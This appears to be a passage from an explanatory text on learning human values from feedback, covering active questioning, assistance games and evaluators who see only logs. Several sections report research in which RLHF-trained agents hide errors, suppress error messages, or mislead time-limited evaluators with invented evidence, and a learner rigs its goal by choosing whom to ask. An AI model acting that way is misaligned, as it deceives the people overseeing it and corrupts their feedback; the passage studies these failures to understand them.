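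Bernheim and Rangel's approach doesn't require a true reward function behind a person's choices. They treat choices as a guide to the person's welfare because the person made them, not because they reveal something deeper. The gaps in their ranking therefore differ from the ambiguities in earlier sections. A new kind of observation could separate two reward functions that fit the old data, but asking about the same options in new circumstances can only remove comparisons from the ranking.

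The ranking could therefore become nearly empty. A literal version would also be too sensitive to occasional mistakes. Someone who picks the better of two trains 99 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of picking the other at least once in 500 questions, and the learner would then drop the comparison. In practice, the learner would need a rule for how many exceptions to ignore.

Bernheim and Rangel recognise that choices could be useless as a guide if an analyst counts those made in every conceivable circumstance, so they let the analyst exclude some circumstances, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. Deciding which to exclude requires a normative assumption. Suppose the dieter from the previous section chooses today to refuse cake tomorrow, but eats it when it arrives. Some people would discard her later choice as a lapse of self-control, and others would discard the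 earlier one because she made it too long before the pleasure of eating. The analyst can't tell from her choices alone which one to discard, and unless someone decides, the method ranks neither option above the other.

### Being wrong about one's own values

People sometimes question their own preferences. Someone who moves to the seaside and finds it dull may say that they were wrong about what they wanted, which suggests that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs in light of evidence. The evidence may include their own reactions, which they can also discount. A person who feels disgust on learning that a dish contains insects might dismiss the feeling as a reflex and decide that the dish is good after all.

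On this view, a reversal may simply show that a person hasn't yet worked out which bet they value more. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students who had played for real money and tried to persuade them to resolve their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after the interviewer explained the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

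The nine who changed their minds may have corrected a mistake, or they may have given in to the interviewer, who was pressing them to be consistent. People's wants can also keep shifting as they think, without ever settling. Getting the same answers from people who heard the arguments in different orders, from interviewers who didn't care about the outcome, would be better evidence of an underlying fact about what people want.

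### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a response model, whereas most work on response models tries to fit the model to people. As in the earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues, they taught participants the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare clips of play. They wanted the answers to follow either total reward or regret, the shortfall from the best available play.

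| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Trained them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | slightly | no clear effect |

Some groups saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to draw attention to where a path leads had no clear effect in the intended direction, but it brought people's answers closer to the regret model. Rewording a question can therefore change the answers in ways its designers don't expect, although the size of these effects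 is uncertain because each group had only nine or ten people.

In most cases, the changed answers also led to better reward functions, but not when people were trained to follow total reward. Their answers fitted the model much better, but a learner using them produced near-optimal play less often than one using untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the known problem that comparisons of total reward may not identify the best policy, even when people follow the model.

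Outside a game, nobody can check a learned reward function against the true one. If people partly construct their preferences when they answer, training them to answer in a certain way may also change what they prefer. Knowing the purpose of the questions can also change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

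They also suggest deliberately asking people more than one kind of question. Winning a lottery is better than losing it when judged by total reward, but buying the ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret, even if it won. These answers conflict only if a learner treats them as answers to the same question. The student's choices and prices are harder to reconcile, because both were supposed to show which bet he valued more.

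## A learner that chooses which questions to ask

In the experiments with bets, the researchers chose the questions in advance. A system that learns from its users usually chooses many of the questions itself, often based on earlier answers. Its data then depend on its own behaviour, but this alone need not stop it from identifying what a person values.

### Why the learner's choices cancel

Suppose a learner asks questions *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and the person gives answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Write *h*ᵢ for the record of the first *i* questions and answers, and π(*q*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁) for the probability that the learner picks question *q*ᵢ after seeing the record so far. If the person's reward function is *R*, the probability of the whole record is

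*P*(*h*ₙ | *R*) = [π(*q*₁) · π(*q*₂ | *h*₁) · … · π(*q*ₙ | *h*ₙ₋₁)] × [*P*(*a*₁ | *q*₁, *R*) · *P*(*a*₂ | *q*₂, *h*₁, *R*) · … · *P*(*a*ₙ | *q*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁, *R*)].

The first bracket covers the learner's choices and the second covers the person's answers. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(*R* | *h*ₙ) = *P*(*R*) · *P*(*h*ₙ | *R*) / Σ *P*(*R*′) · *P*(*h*ₙ | *R*′),

where the sum runs over the hypothesis class. The learner doesn't know *R* and chooses only on the basis of the record, so *R* does not appear in the first bracket. That bracket is therefore the same number above the line and in every term below it, and it cancels. The learner should draw the same conclusion as if someone else had chosen the same questions.

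Suppose a person accepts either 20 or 80 per cent of night trains, and a booking system offers one every week until they accept. They refuse three times and then accept. The probability of this sequence is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 if the rate is 20 per cent, and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 if it is 80 per cent. The evidence therefore favours the lower rate by 16 to 1. The ratio would be the same if the system had planned four offers from the start.

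Simple averages don't have this protection. Suppose someone enjoys a dish half the time, and a learner serves it again only if they enjoyed the first serving. Half of the records will show one bad serving, a quarter will show two good ones, and a quarter will show a good one followed by a bad one. The share of good servings, averaged across these records, is 37.5 per cent, so a learner that relied on it would underrate the dish.

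In active learning, the learner picks its own questions, and many methods choose them using only the record. The algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chooses each comparison from a fixed pool based on its current beliefs, then updates those beliefs with the answer before choosing again.

### What the cancellation requires

The record has to include every question and answer. If the booking system kept only the offer that the person accepted, the record would give no evidence about their acceptance rate, because either kind of person accepts eventually. Reading it as the answer to a single question would wrongly favour the 80 per cent rate by 4 to 1.

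Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that when an evaluator can't say which of two options is better, researchers commonly discard the comparison. But the evaluator may be torn because, for example, one car is faster and the other is safer, and then the refusal to choose shows where their aims conflict. The paper therefore adds "incomparable" to the possible answers, alongside a preference for either option and indifference.

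The learner's choices also must not depend on unrecorded facts about the person. If a travel agent who has known someone for years chooses which trains the system offers them, the offer of a night train is itself evidence that they like night trains. The first bracket then depends on *R* and no longer cancels.

The second bracket never cancels, so the response model has to be right about the questions the learner asks, including any effect the questions have on the answers. If a learner assumes that the student's choices and prices in the previous section reflect a single ranking, it can now control which bet comes out ahead by asking for more choices or more prices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds one effect of the question into the model. Before each comparison, a robot sets a term in the model that represents which features of the two options the person will pay attention to.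 This helps only if people do attend to those features.

Finally, *R* has to stay the same throughout, and it won't if the questions change what the person wants. A later section covers this case.

### A question the learner never asks

The cancellation guarantees that the learner interprets its data correctly, but the data may still lack information the learner needs. If two reward functions imply different answers to only one question, the learner can't distinguish them unless it asks that question.

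Suppose a learner serves someone dinner every evening. Dish A is worth 0.5 to them. Dish B is worth either 1 or 0, and the learner thinks the probability that it is worth 1 is 0.4, so its expected value is 0.4. A learner that always serves the dish with the higher expected value will serve A forever. Its estimate for B is reasonable, but it stays at 40 per cent because the learner never serves B. Among a thousand such people, about 400 would have been happier with B every night.

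If the learner asks once whether the person likes B, and they know the answer, it can serve B to those who do and A to everyone else. The expected value of later meals rises to

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If the person has to taste B to find out, the trial loses 0.1 at the first meal and gains 0.2 at each later one, so the gain exceeds the loss by the second meal. A learner that discounts the future heavily could still refuse, because with a discount factor of γ per meal, the trial is worthwhile only if γ is above one third.

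A single trial may not be enough either. Suppose 20 per cent of tastings give a misleading reaction. After one bad reaction, the probability that the person likes B falls from 40 to about 14 per cent, so a learner that now serves whichever option looks better returns to A for good. This happens to one in five of the people who like B.

Stopping early isn't always a mistake. If B could be worth at most 0.45, a learner that never tried it would fail to identify the person's reward function but would still serve the right dish.

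### Choosing informative questions

A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, also called mutual information. For a question *q*, this is

*H*(answer to *q*) − average of *H*(answer to *q* | *R*),

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits and the average runs over the reward functions the learner still considers possible. The rule favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict but could predict if it knew *R*. A choice between two options that the person likes equally scores badly because the answer would be a coin toss even then.

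Asking about dish B would gain 0.97 bits if the person knows the answer. Suppose there is also a dish C, equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.4. Asking about C would gain a full bit, but neither answer would make C worth serving. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem. The learner can ask clinicians only a limited number of questions, each comparing two outcomes. Each time, it chooses the comparison that it expects to reveal most about the treatment effect it needs to estimate, which may differ from the one that reveals most about the clinicians' preferences as a whole.

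A learner can need far fewer comparisons if it chooses them well. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested this in a simulation of a person working with a robot. To reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10 per cent, the learner needed 958 comparisons chosen at random, 563 chosen by mutual information, or 413 chosen by a rule that also favours pairs near an unresolved boundary between better and worse. The paper suggests that mutual information can lead the learner to ask about outcomes for which it has little data, where its candidate models disagree mainly because they extrapolate differently.

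These rules can only choose from an existing list of questions. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead generates new comparisons, which could help when no listed pair separates the remaining candidates.

### Choosing the environment

A learner that watches a person act can influence its data by changing the person's circumstances. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that designs a series of environments and sees the person act optimally in each. The person's reward depends only on the situation they are in.

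In the ideal case, the learner decides where every action leads. To compare two situations, it puts the person in one and lets them stay or move to the other. A single environment can hold many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best situation, and the same procedure finds the worst. The learner then scores the worst situation 0 and the best 1. In every other situation, it lets the person choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability *α* and to the best with probability 1 − *α*. Each choice halves the range of values the situation could have. For example, someone who values being at home at 0.3 takes the gamble when *α* is 0.5, refuses it at 0.75 and takes it at 0.625.

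With 100 situations, the learner needs seven rounds to find the best, seven to find the worst and seven more to estimate the values of all the others to within 0.01. In general, Amin and Singh's method needs a number of environments proportional to log(*d*/*ε*) for *d* situations and an accuracy of *ε*.

The method can't detect a constant added to every reward or a positive number that multiplies every reward. Amin and Singh regard this as harmless because neither change affects the best policy in any of their environments. Their environments never end, but a constant can matter when a task can end early, as the section on comparisons showed. No series of environments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which fits all behaviour. The method also assumes that the person acts optimally, so it doesn't help when the person makes unknown mistakes.

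Most learners have much less control. Amin and Singh simulated one that could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner chose mazes greedily, each time looking for the one that would rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best result from a single maze was an error of more than 5. The random methods seemed to stop improving, probably because the mazes they tended to produce provided little new information.

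*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known reward for each task to the person's unknown reward. The known reward fixes the unit of value, so a learner that can choose the tasks can identify the person's reward function up to an added constant. If somebody else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify it, for instance because every task is the same.

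Amin and colleagues prove that such a learner still makes at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*) mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. A mistake is a policy that is worse for the person than the best policy by more than *ε*, and the person has to notice it and demonstrate something better. Someone who knows they prefer dish B to dish A would report A as a mistake at the first meal. The guarantee doesn't help someone who would prefer B but has never tasted it, because they wouldn't notice the mistake.

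### When the person acts to teach

People who know that a system is learning from them may change their behaviour to help it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game in which the person and the learner both receive the person's reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*).

The reward depends on the situation *s*, the person's action *a*ᴴ, the learner's action *a*ᴿ, and a parameter *θ* that describes what the person values. Only the person knows *θ*, but both know how likely each value of *θ* was at the start. Researchers now usually call this kind of game an assistance game.

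In their example, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person makes two items in any combination. The learner sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49. If the person ignores how their choice affects the learner, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The learner concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the learner makes 50 of each, worth 50.

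Making one of each is best when 51 is more than both 92*θ* and 92(1 − *θ*), which is when *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the learner would make one of each only if *θ* were exactly 0.5. So making two staples is slightly different evidence about *θ* when the person is teaching, and the response model has to allow for this. Even then, the learner finds out only which of three ranges *θ* falls in, but that is enough to choose between its three actions.

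Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid for the first half of a task. The robot then starts from a random place and acts alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration gave up some reward to visit other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed better and estimated the rewards more accurately after teaching demonstrations. It learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

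No people took part, and the simulated teacher was programmed with how the robot would interpret each route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal solutions assume the two sides can coordinate perfectly in advance, which isn't realistic.

A learner can do badly if it is wrong about whether the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Someone who wants shape X has to put the next block at the side. For shape Y, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the robot initially gives X a probability of 25 per cent and assumes that the person isn't teaching. When it sees a block at the side, the probability of X rises only to

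0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4,

so it builds Y. A block on top would also lead it to build Y, so a person who wants X can't get it. A robot that assumes the person is teaching would infer X from a block at the side, because someone who wanted Y would have made that clear by using the top.

If a quarter of people want X, these are the chances that the robot builds the wrong shape:

| | The person isn't teaching | The person is teaching |
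|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes no teaching | 25% | 25% |
| Robot assumes teaching | 37.5% | 0% |

The robot that assumes teaching does worst when that assumption is wrong, because half of the people who want Y put the block at the side without meaning anything by it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that, in any game with a shared reward, a learner does better when it wrongly assumes a person isn't teaching than when it wrongly assumes they are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue, however, that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive to people, even if its assumption is inaccurate. In this example, anyone who understands how the robot interprets their actions can get the shape they want. Which design is better therefore depends on how many users understand this, which can't be determined mathematically.

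### Assistance games on a larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and combines these predictions with a search over its own possible moves.

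Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent and left the person with 241. Real players rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

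Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of the person, which they based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They knew the correct plan in every training session, so they could teach the network to predict it, but nobody has such a plan for what a person values in general. They also note that rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it places itself could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from building in order to place more of the blocks.

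Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove guarantees for a person and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn how to communicate. The benchmark is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over *T* rounds, the shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly in proportion to *T*³ᐟ⁴, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of *T*. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

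These guarantees require the assistant to see the reward after every round, which removes much of the difficulty of learning what someone values. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but they must be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they might if the assistant's help changes what the person wants.

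## Evaluators who see only part of what the learner did

A learner can choose its own questions without harm as long as the person can see what each question is about, but often they can't. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see only a short log of what it did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that checking an agent's actions takes more resources as its tasks get more complex. The evaluator then judges what they think happened, and the learner can affect this judgment by changing what the evaluator sees.

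### Judging from a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who sees only an observation *o*, such as a log, while the learner sees everything. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about how likely each sequence of events *s* is. If *G*(*s*) is the total value of *s* to the evaluator, they expect the events behind the log to be worth

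*V*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) · *G*(*s*).

When the evaluators compare two logs, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected values in place of rewards. If they saw everything, *V* would equal *G*, and unlimited comparisons would determine *G* up to a constant.

Suppose an evaluator sees a log with no error messages and believes there is a 0.8 probability that the task succeeded and a 0.2 probability that it failed and the system hid the error. We set the value of doing nothing at zero. If the evaluator's feedback implies that such a log is worth 6 on average, at least two explanations fit.

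| | Value of success | Value of hidden failure | Average for a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 10 | −10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| Candidate 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |

One equation can't determine two values, however many times the evaluator answers. The choice matters because under candidate 2 the system should fail and hide the failure even when it could succeed. Most of us would dismiss candidate 2 immediately, but based on what we already know about people rather than on the feedback.

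Lang and colleagues prove that another value function predicts the same comparisons exactly when it differs from *G* by a constant plus some function *D* for which

Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) · *D*(*s*) = 0

for every observation *o*. In other words, *D* is a difference in value that the evaluator's beliefs average away. Between the two candidates, *D* is −5 for success and 20 for hidden failure, and 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best in the original environment, but this kind of difference can.

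### When knowing the beliefs is enough

Suppose some clean logs also show that an automatic test passed, which raises the evaluator's confidence in success to 95 per cent. If the evaluator places no value on the test itself, these logs should be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9 under candidate 1 and 5.25 under candidate 2. The learner now has two equations with different weights, so it can solve for both values. If the test result left the evaluator's confidence at 80 per cent, the second equation would only repeat the first.

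This works because we assumed that success is worth the same with or without the test. Without that assumption, each new kind of log would add new unknown values. In the model of Lang and colleagues, such links between values come from requiring *G* to be a sum of rewards for individual situations. This requirement also limits what *D* can be.

They give two examples in which an agent installs software. In one, it can install NumPy, a Python library, either silently or with a long log, and the links are enough to determine *G* up to a constant. In the other, it installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips, and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator with or without suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only an average over the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with suppressed errors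 fits the feedback, and an agent that used it would suppress them.

The learner also has to know the evaluator's beliefs, which it can't work out from the comparisons alone. For example, a clean log would also be worth 6 to an evaluator who was 60 per cent confident that it meant success, and who valued success at 10 and hidden failure at 0. This is the same problem as unknown mistakes, except that the unknown part of the planner is the evaluator's beliefs.

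Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. However, the guarantee is weak when the evaluator interprets different logs in nearly the same way. Suppose candidate 1 is true and the evaluator is 80 per cent confident of success after one log and 81 per cent after another, so it values the logs at 6 and 6.2. A learner that assumes 80 and 82 per cent will infer values of 8 for success and −2 for hidden failure, instead of 10 and −10.

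### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Standard RLHF ignores the evaluator's beliefs and treats *V*(*o*) as the value of what really happened. It therefore gives a hidden failure the same score as a success with a clean log.

Suppose candidate 1 is true and the task succeeds half the time, whatever the system does. An evaluator who thought the system hid a quarter of its errors would then be 80 per cent confident after a clean log that the task had succeeded. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, because the evaluator can fix the error. After a success, the system can also produce a long log that proves the task succeeded, but reading the log reduces the value of the success by 3, to 7.

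| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors, short log after success | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hides errors, short log after success | 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Shows errors, long log after success | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides errors, long log after success | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 0 |

The overestimate is how far an outcome's apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimate is the reverse. For example, a hidden failure appears to be worth 6 but is worth −10, so the overestimate is 16. Under the second policy, hidden failures happen half the time. With enough feedback, standard RLHF would choose the last policy, which has the highest apparent value and the lowest true value.

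Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with another. It shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate and apparent value are both higher, and *overjustification* if its average underestimate and true value are both lower. Compared with the first policy in the table, the second shows deceptive inflation, the third shows overjustification and the fourth shows both. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

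Their theorem assumes that a given situation always produces the same observation, although different situations may look alike. It also assumes that the learner applies standard RLHF to unlimited comparisons and finds a policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy isn't truly optimal, and some truly optimal policy has a lower apparent value, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with that optimal policy.

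The reason is that, for any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The learned policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal one but a lower true value. So its average overestimate is higher (deceptive inflation) or its average underestimate is lower (overjustification). The definitions and the proof don't require the system to intend to deceive anyone. The theorem doesn't show how often the best policy and the best-looking policy differ, or by how much.

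A more sceptical evaluator wouldn't solve the problem in this example. Hiding errors makes the system look better whenever the evaluator's confidence in a clean log is above 40 per cent, and producing long logs does so whenever that confidence is below 85 per cent, so at least one of the two works at any level of confidence.

Knowing how the system behaves would help the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true average values are equal for an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment. Someone who knew that the system hid every error would expect a clean log to be worth 0, the true average for the second policy. But evaluators are unlikely to know this much during training, when the policy keeps changing.

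### A wrong response model or missing information

Standard RLHF fails here because its response model wrongly assumes that evaluators see everything. Better assumptions about the evaluator can correct this error without new data, but the learner may still be unable to identify *G*. It then needs another kind of feedback or an assumption about what people value.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four versions of their software examples, using a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the best policy in three, but in the fourth it still hid errors because the feedback left *G* ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the value functions that fit the feedback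 lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF, so a correct response model does not guarantee improvement.

Evaluators can get the missing information by occasionally doing a complete check. In the clean-log example, an evaluator who saw the full record of a hidden failure and compared it with a success would soon rule out one of the two candidates. Evaluators could also ask the system what happened, but this would help only if they could tell whether its answers were true.

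### Wrong answers that people approve

Evaluators who have the whole record may still miss much of it if they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes language models better at convincing such evaluators that wrong answers are correct. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs.

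The evaluators with time limits judged the finished models and gave no feedback during training. For the reading questions, the training reward came from one of two reward models. One learned from earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from people's votes between chatbots' answers. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

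Wen and colleagues then sampled 250 questions for each task and asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The 35 people who judged reading answers had three minutes for each answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
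|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently, with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and approval of wrong answers increased much less.

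The reading results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so their rewards could depend on whether an argument sounded right but not on whether the passage supported it. The code also cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of training examples, the language model itself didn't have enough text to determine the answer.

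Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot votes. Accuracy had originally gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. Without the full passages, the other changes left it close to chance. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on feedback can reward systems for misleading people. This has happened in systems trained on users' reactions, which a later section covers.

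In a reply in the LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check long texts, and that many companies also cut texts short. This reasonably defends using a reward that can't detect every mistake. But Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns a learner that sees everything, whereas the learner in Wen and colleagues' experiment usually couldn't find the right answer, so it had little to gain except by sounding convincing.

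The programming results are more persuasive. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect. The reward also matched real evaluators' ratings almost as closely as those ratings matched each other.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

If the learner knows what an evaluator believes, it can treat their feedback as a judgement of the behaviour they think they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of people who watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought it was holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew about this mistaken belief could conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

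They consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, as the earlier model requires. Instead, they assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a task succeeded and whether the user knows about any problems. If the person gives feature *i* a value *w*ᵢ, then

*G*(*s*) = Σ λᵢ(*s*) · *w*ᵢ and *V*(*o*) = Σ εᵢ(*o*) · *w*ᵢ,

where λᵢ(*s*) is how strongly the feature is really present and εᵢ(*o*) is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be. The learner then needs to find only one number for each feature. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity in *G*. This is the case, for instance, when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

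The evaluator therefore doesn't have to judge every kind of behaviour correctly. Someone who can't follow a long mathematical proof may still show how much they value correctness by judging short ones. To apply that preference to long proofs, the learner has to be able to tell whether they are correct.

The learner doesn't need to know the person's exact features either. Its own belief model is good enough if it is complete and *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every value function and pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. Adding features makes the model more likely to cover the true one, but each one adds an unknown value and makes completeness harder to achieve.

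The approach also assumes that total value is a weighted sum of features. If someone minds a missing error message only when the task has failed, the learner needs a separate feature for that combination.

Evaluators also have beliefs about what a system will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a person who prefers a risky route because they expect the trained agent to act optimally. If it doesn't, the result could be catastrophic. In the paper's experiment, priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Two people with the same values could therefore watch the same clip, agree about what happened and still give different answers. A learner that modelled only their beliefs about the clip would mistake this for a difference in values.

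## A learner that can choose whose answer counts

A learner that chooses which evaluator to ask can control what it learns, even if all the evaluators are honest and see everything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who chooses one parent to ask whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it gets a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

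The child is the learner, and the parents are the evaluators. Choosing a question is harmless when the learner treats the answer as evidence about something fixed. A child who wanted to find out which career suited them and knew that their mother recommended banking to everyone would learn nothing from her answer. But the child in the example follows a rule that the first answer decides their career. If the child also picks the parent who leads to the highest expected reward, scored by the goal they will have adopted by then, they will ask whichever parent is more likely to say "banker".

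### Three pairs of parents

How much control this gives the child depends on what they expect the parents to say. Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases.

| What the child expects | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
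| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

When the parents agree on a career, their shared opinion is a fact about the world that the child can learn by asking either of them. But a child who knows that only the mother will say "banker" chooses their own career by choosing which parent to ask.

In the middle case, the child can't push the result towards banking, because the odds are the same for both parents, but the child isn't discovering a fact either. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child in this family becomes certain of banking after asking the mother, or of medicine after asking the father, even though neither answer rules out that they live in this family. If the process tracked a fact, that fact would have to be both "banker" and "doctor" in the same family, which is impossible.

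In general, the child can't shift the odds by choosing which parent to ask if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. There is a fact to learn only if the parents never disagree. Even a slight imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement makes the child prefer to ask one parent. If the mother says "banker" 51 per cent of the time and the father 50 per cent, asking her is worth 5.59 and asking him is worth 5.5.

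### The definitions

Let *h* be the complete record of what the learner did and observed. A learning process is a rule that gives *P*(*R* | *h*), the probability of each reward function *R* given that record. Let *μ* be a possible world, such as one of the four possible families. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule *P*(*R* | *μ*) links worlds to reward functions so that

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) · *P*(*μ* | *h*)

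for every reward function and every record, where the sum runs over possible worlds. The learner's actions can then help it find out which world it is in, but can't change which reward function belongs to that world.

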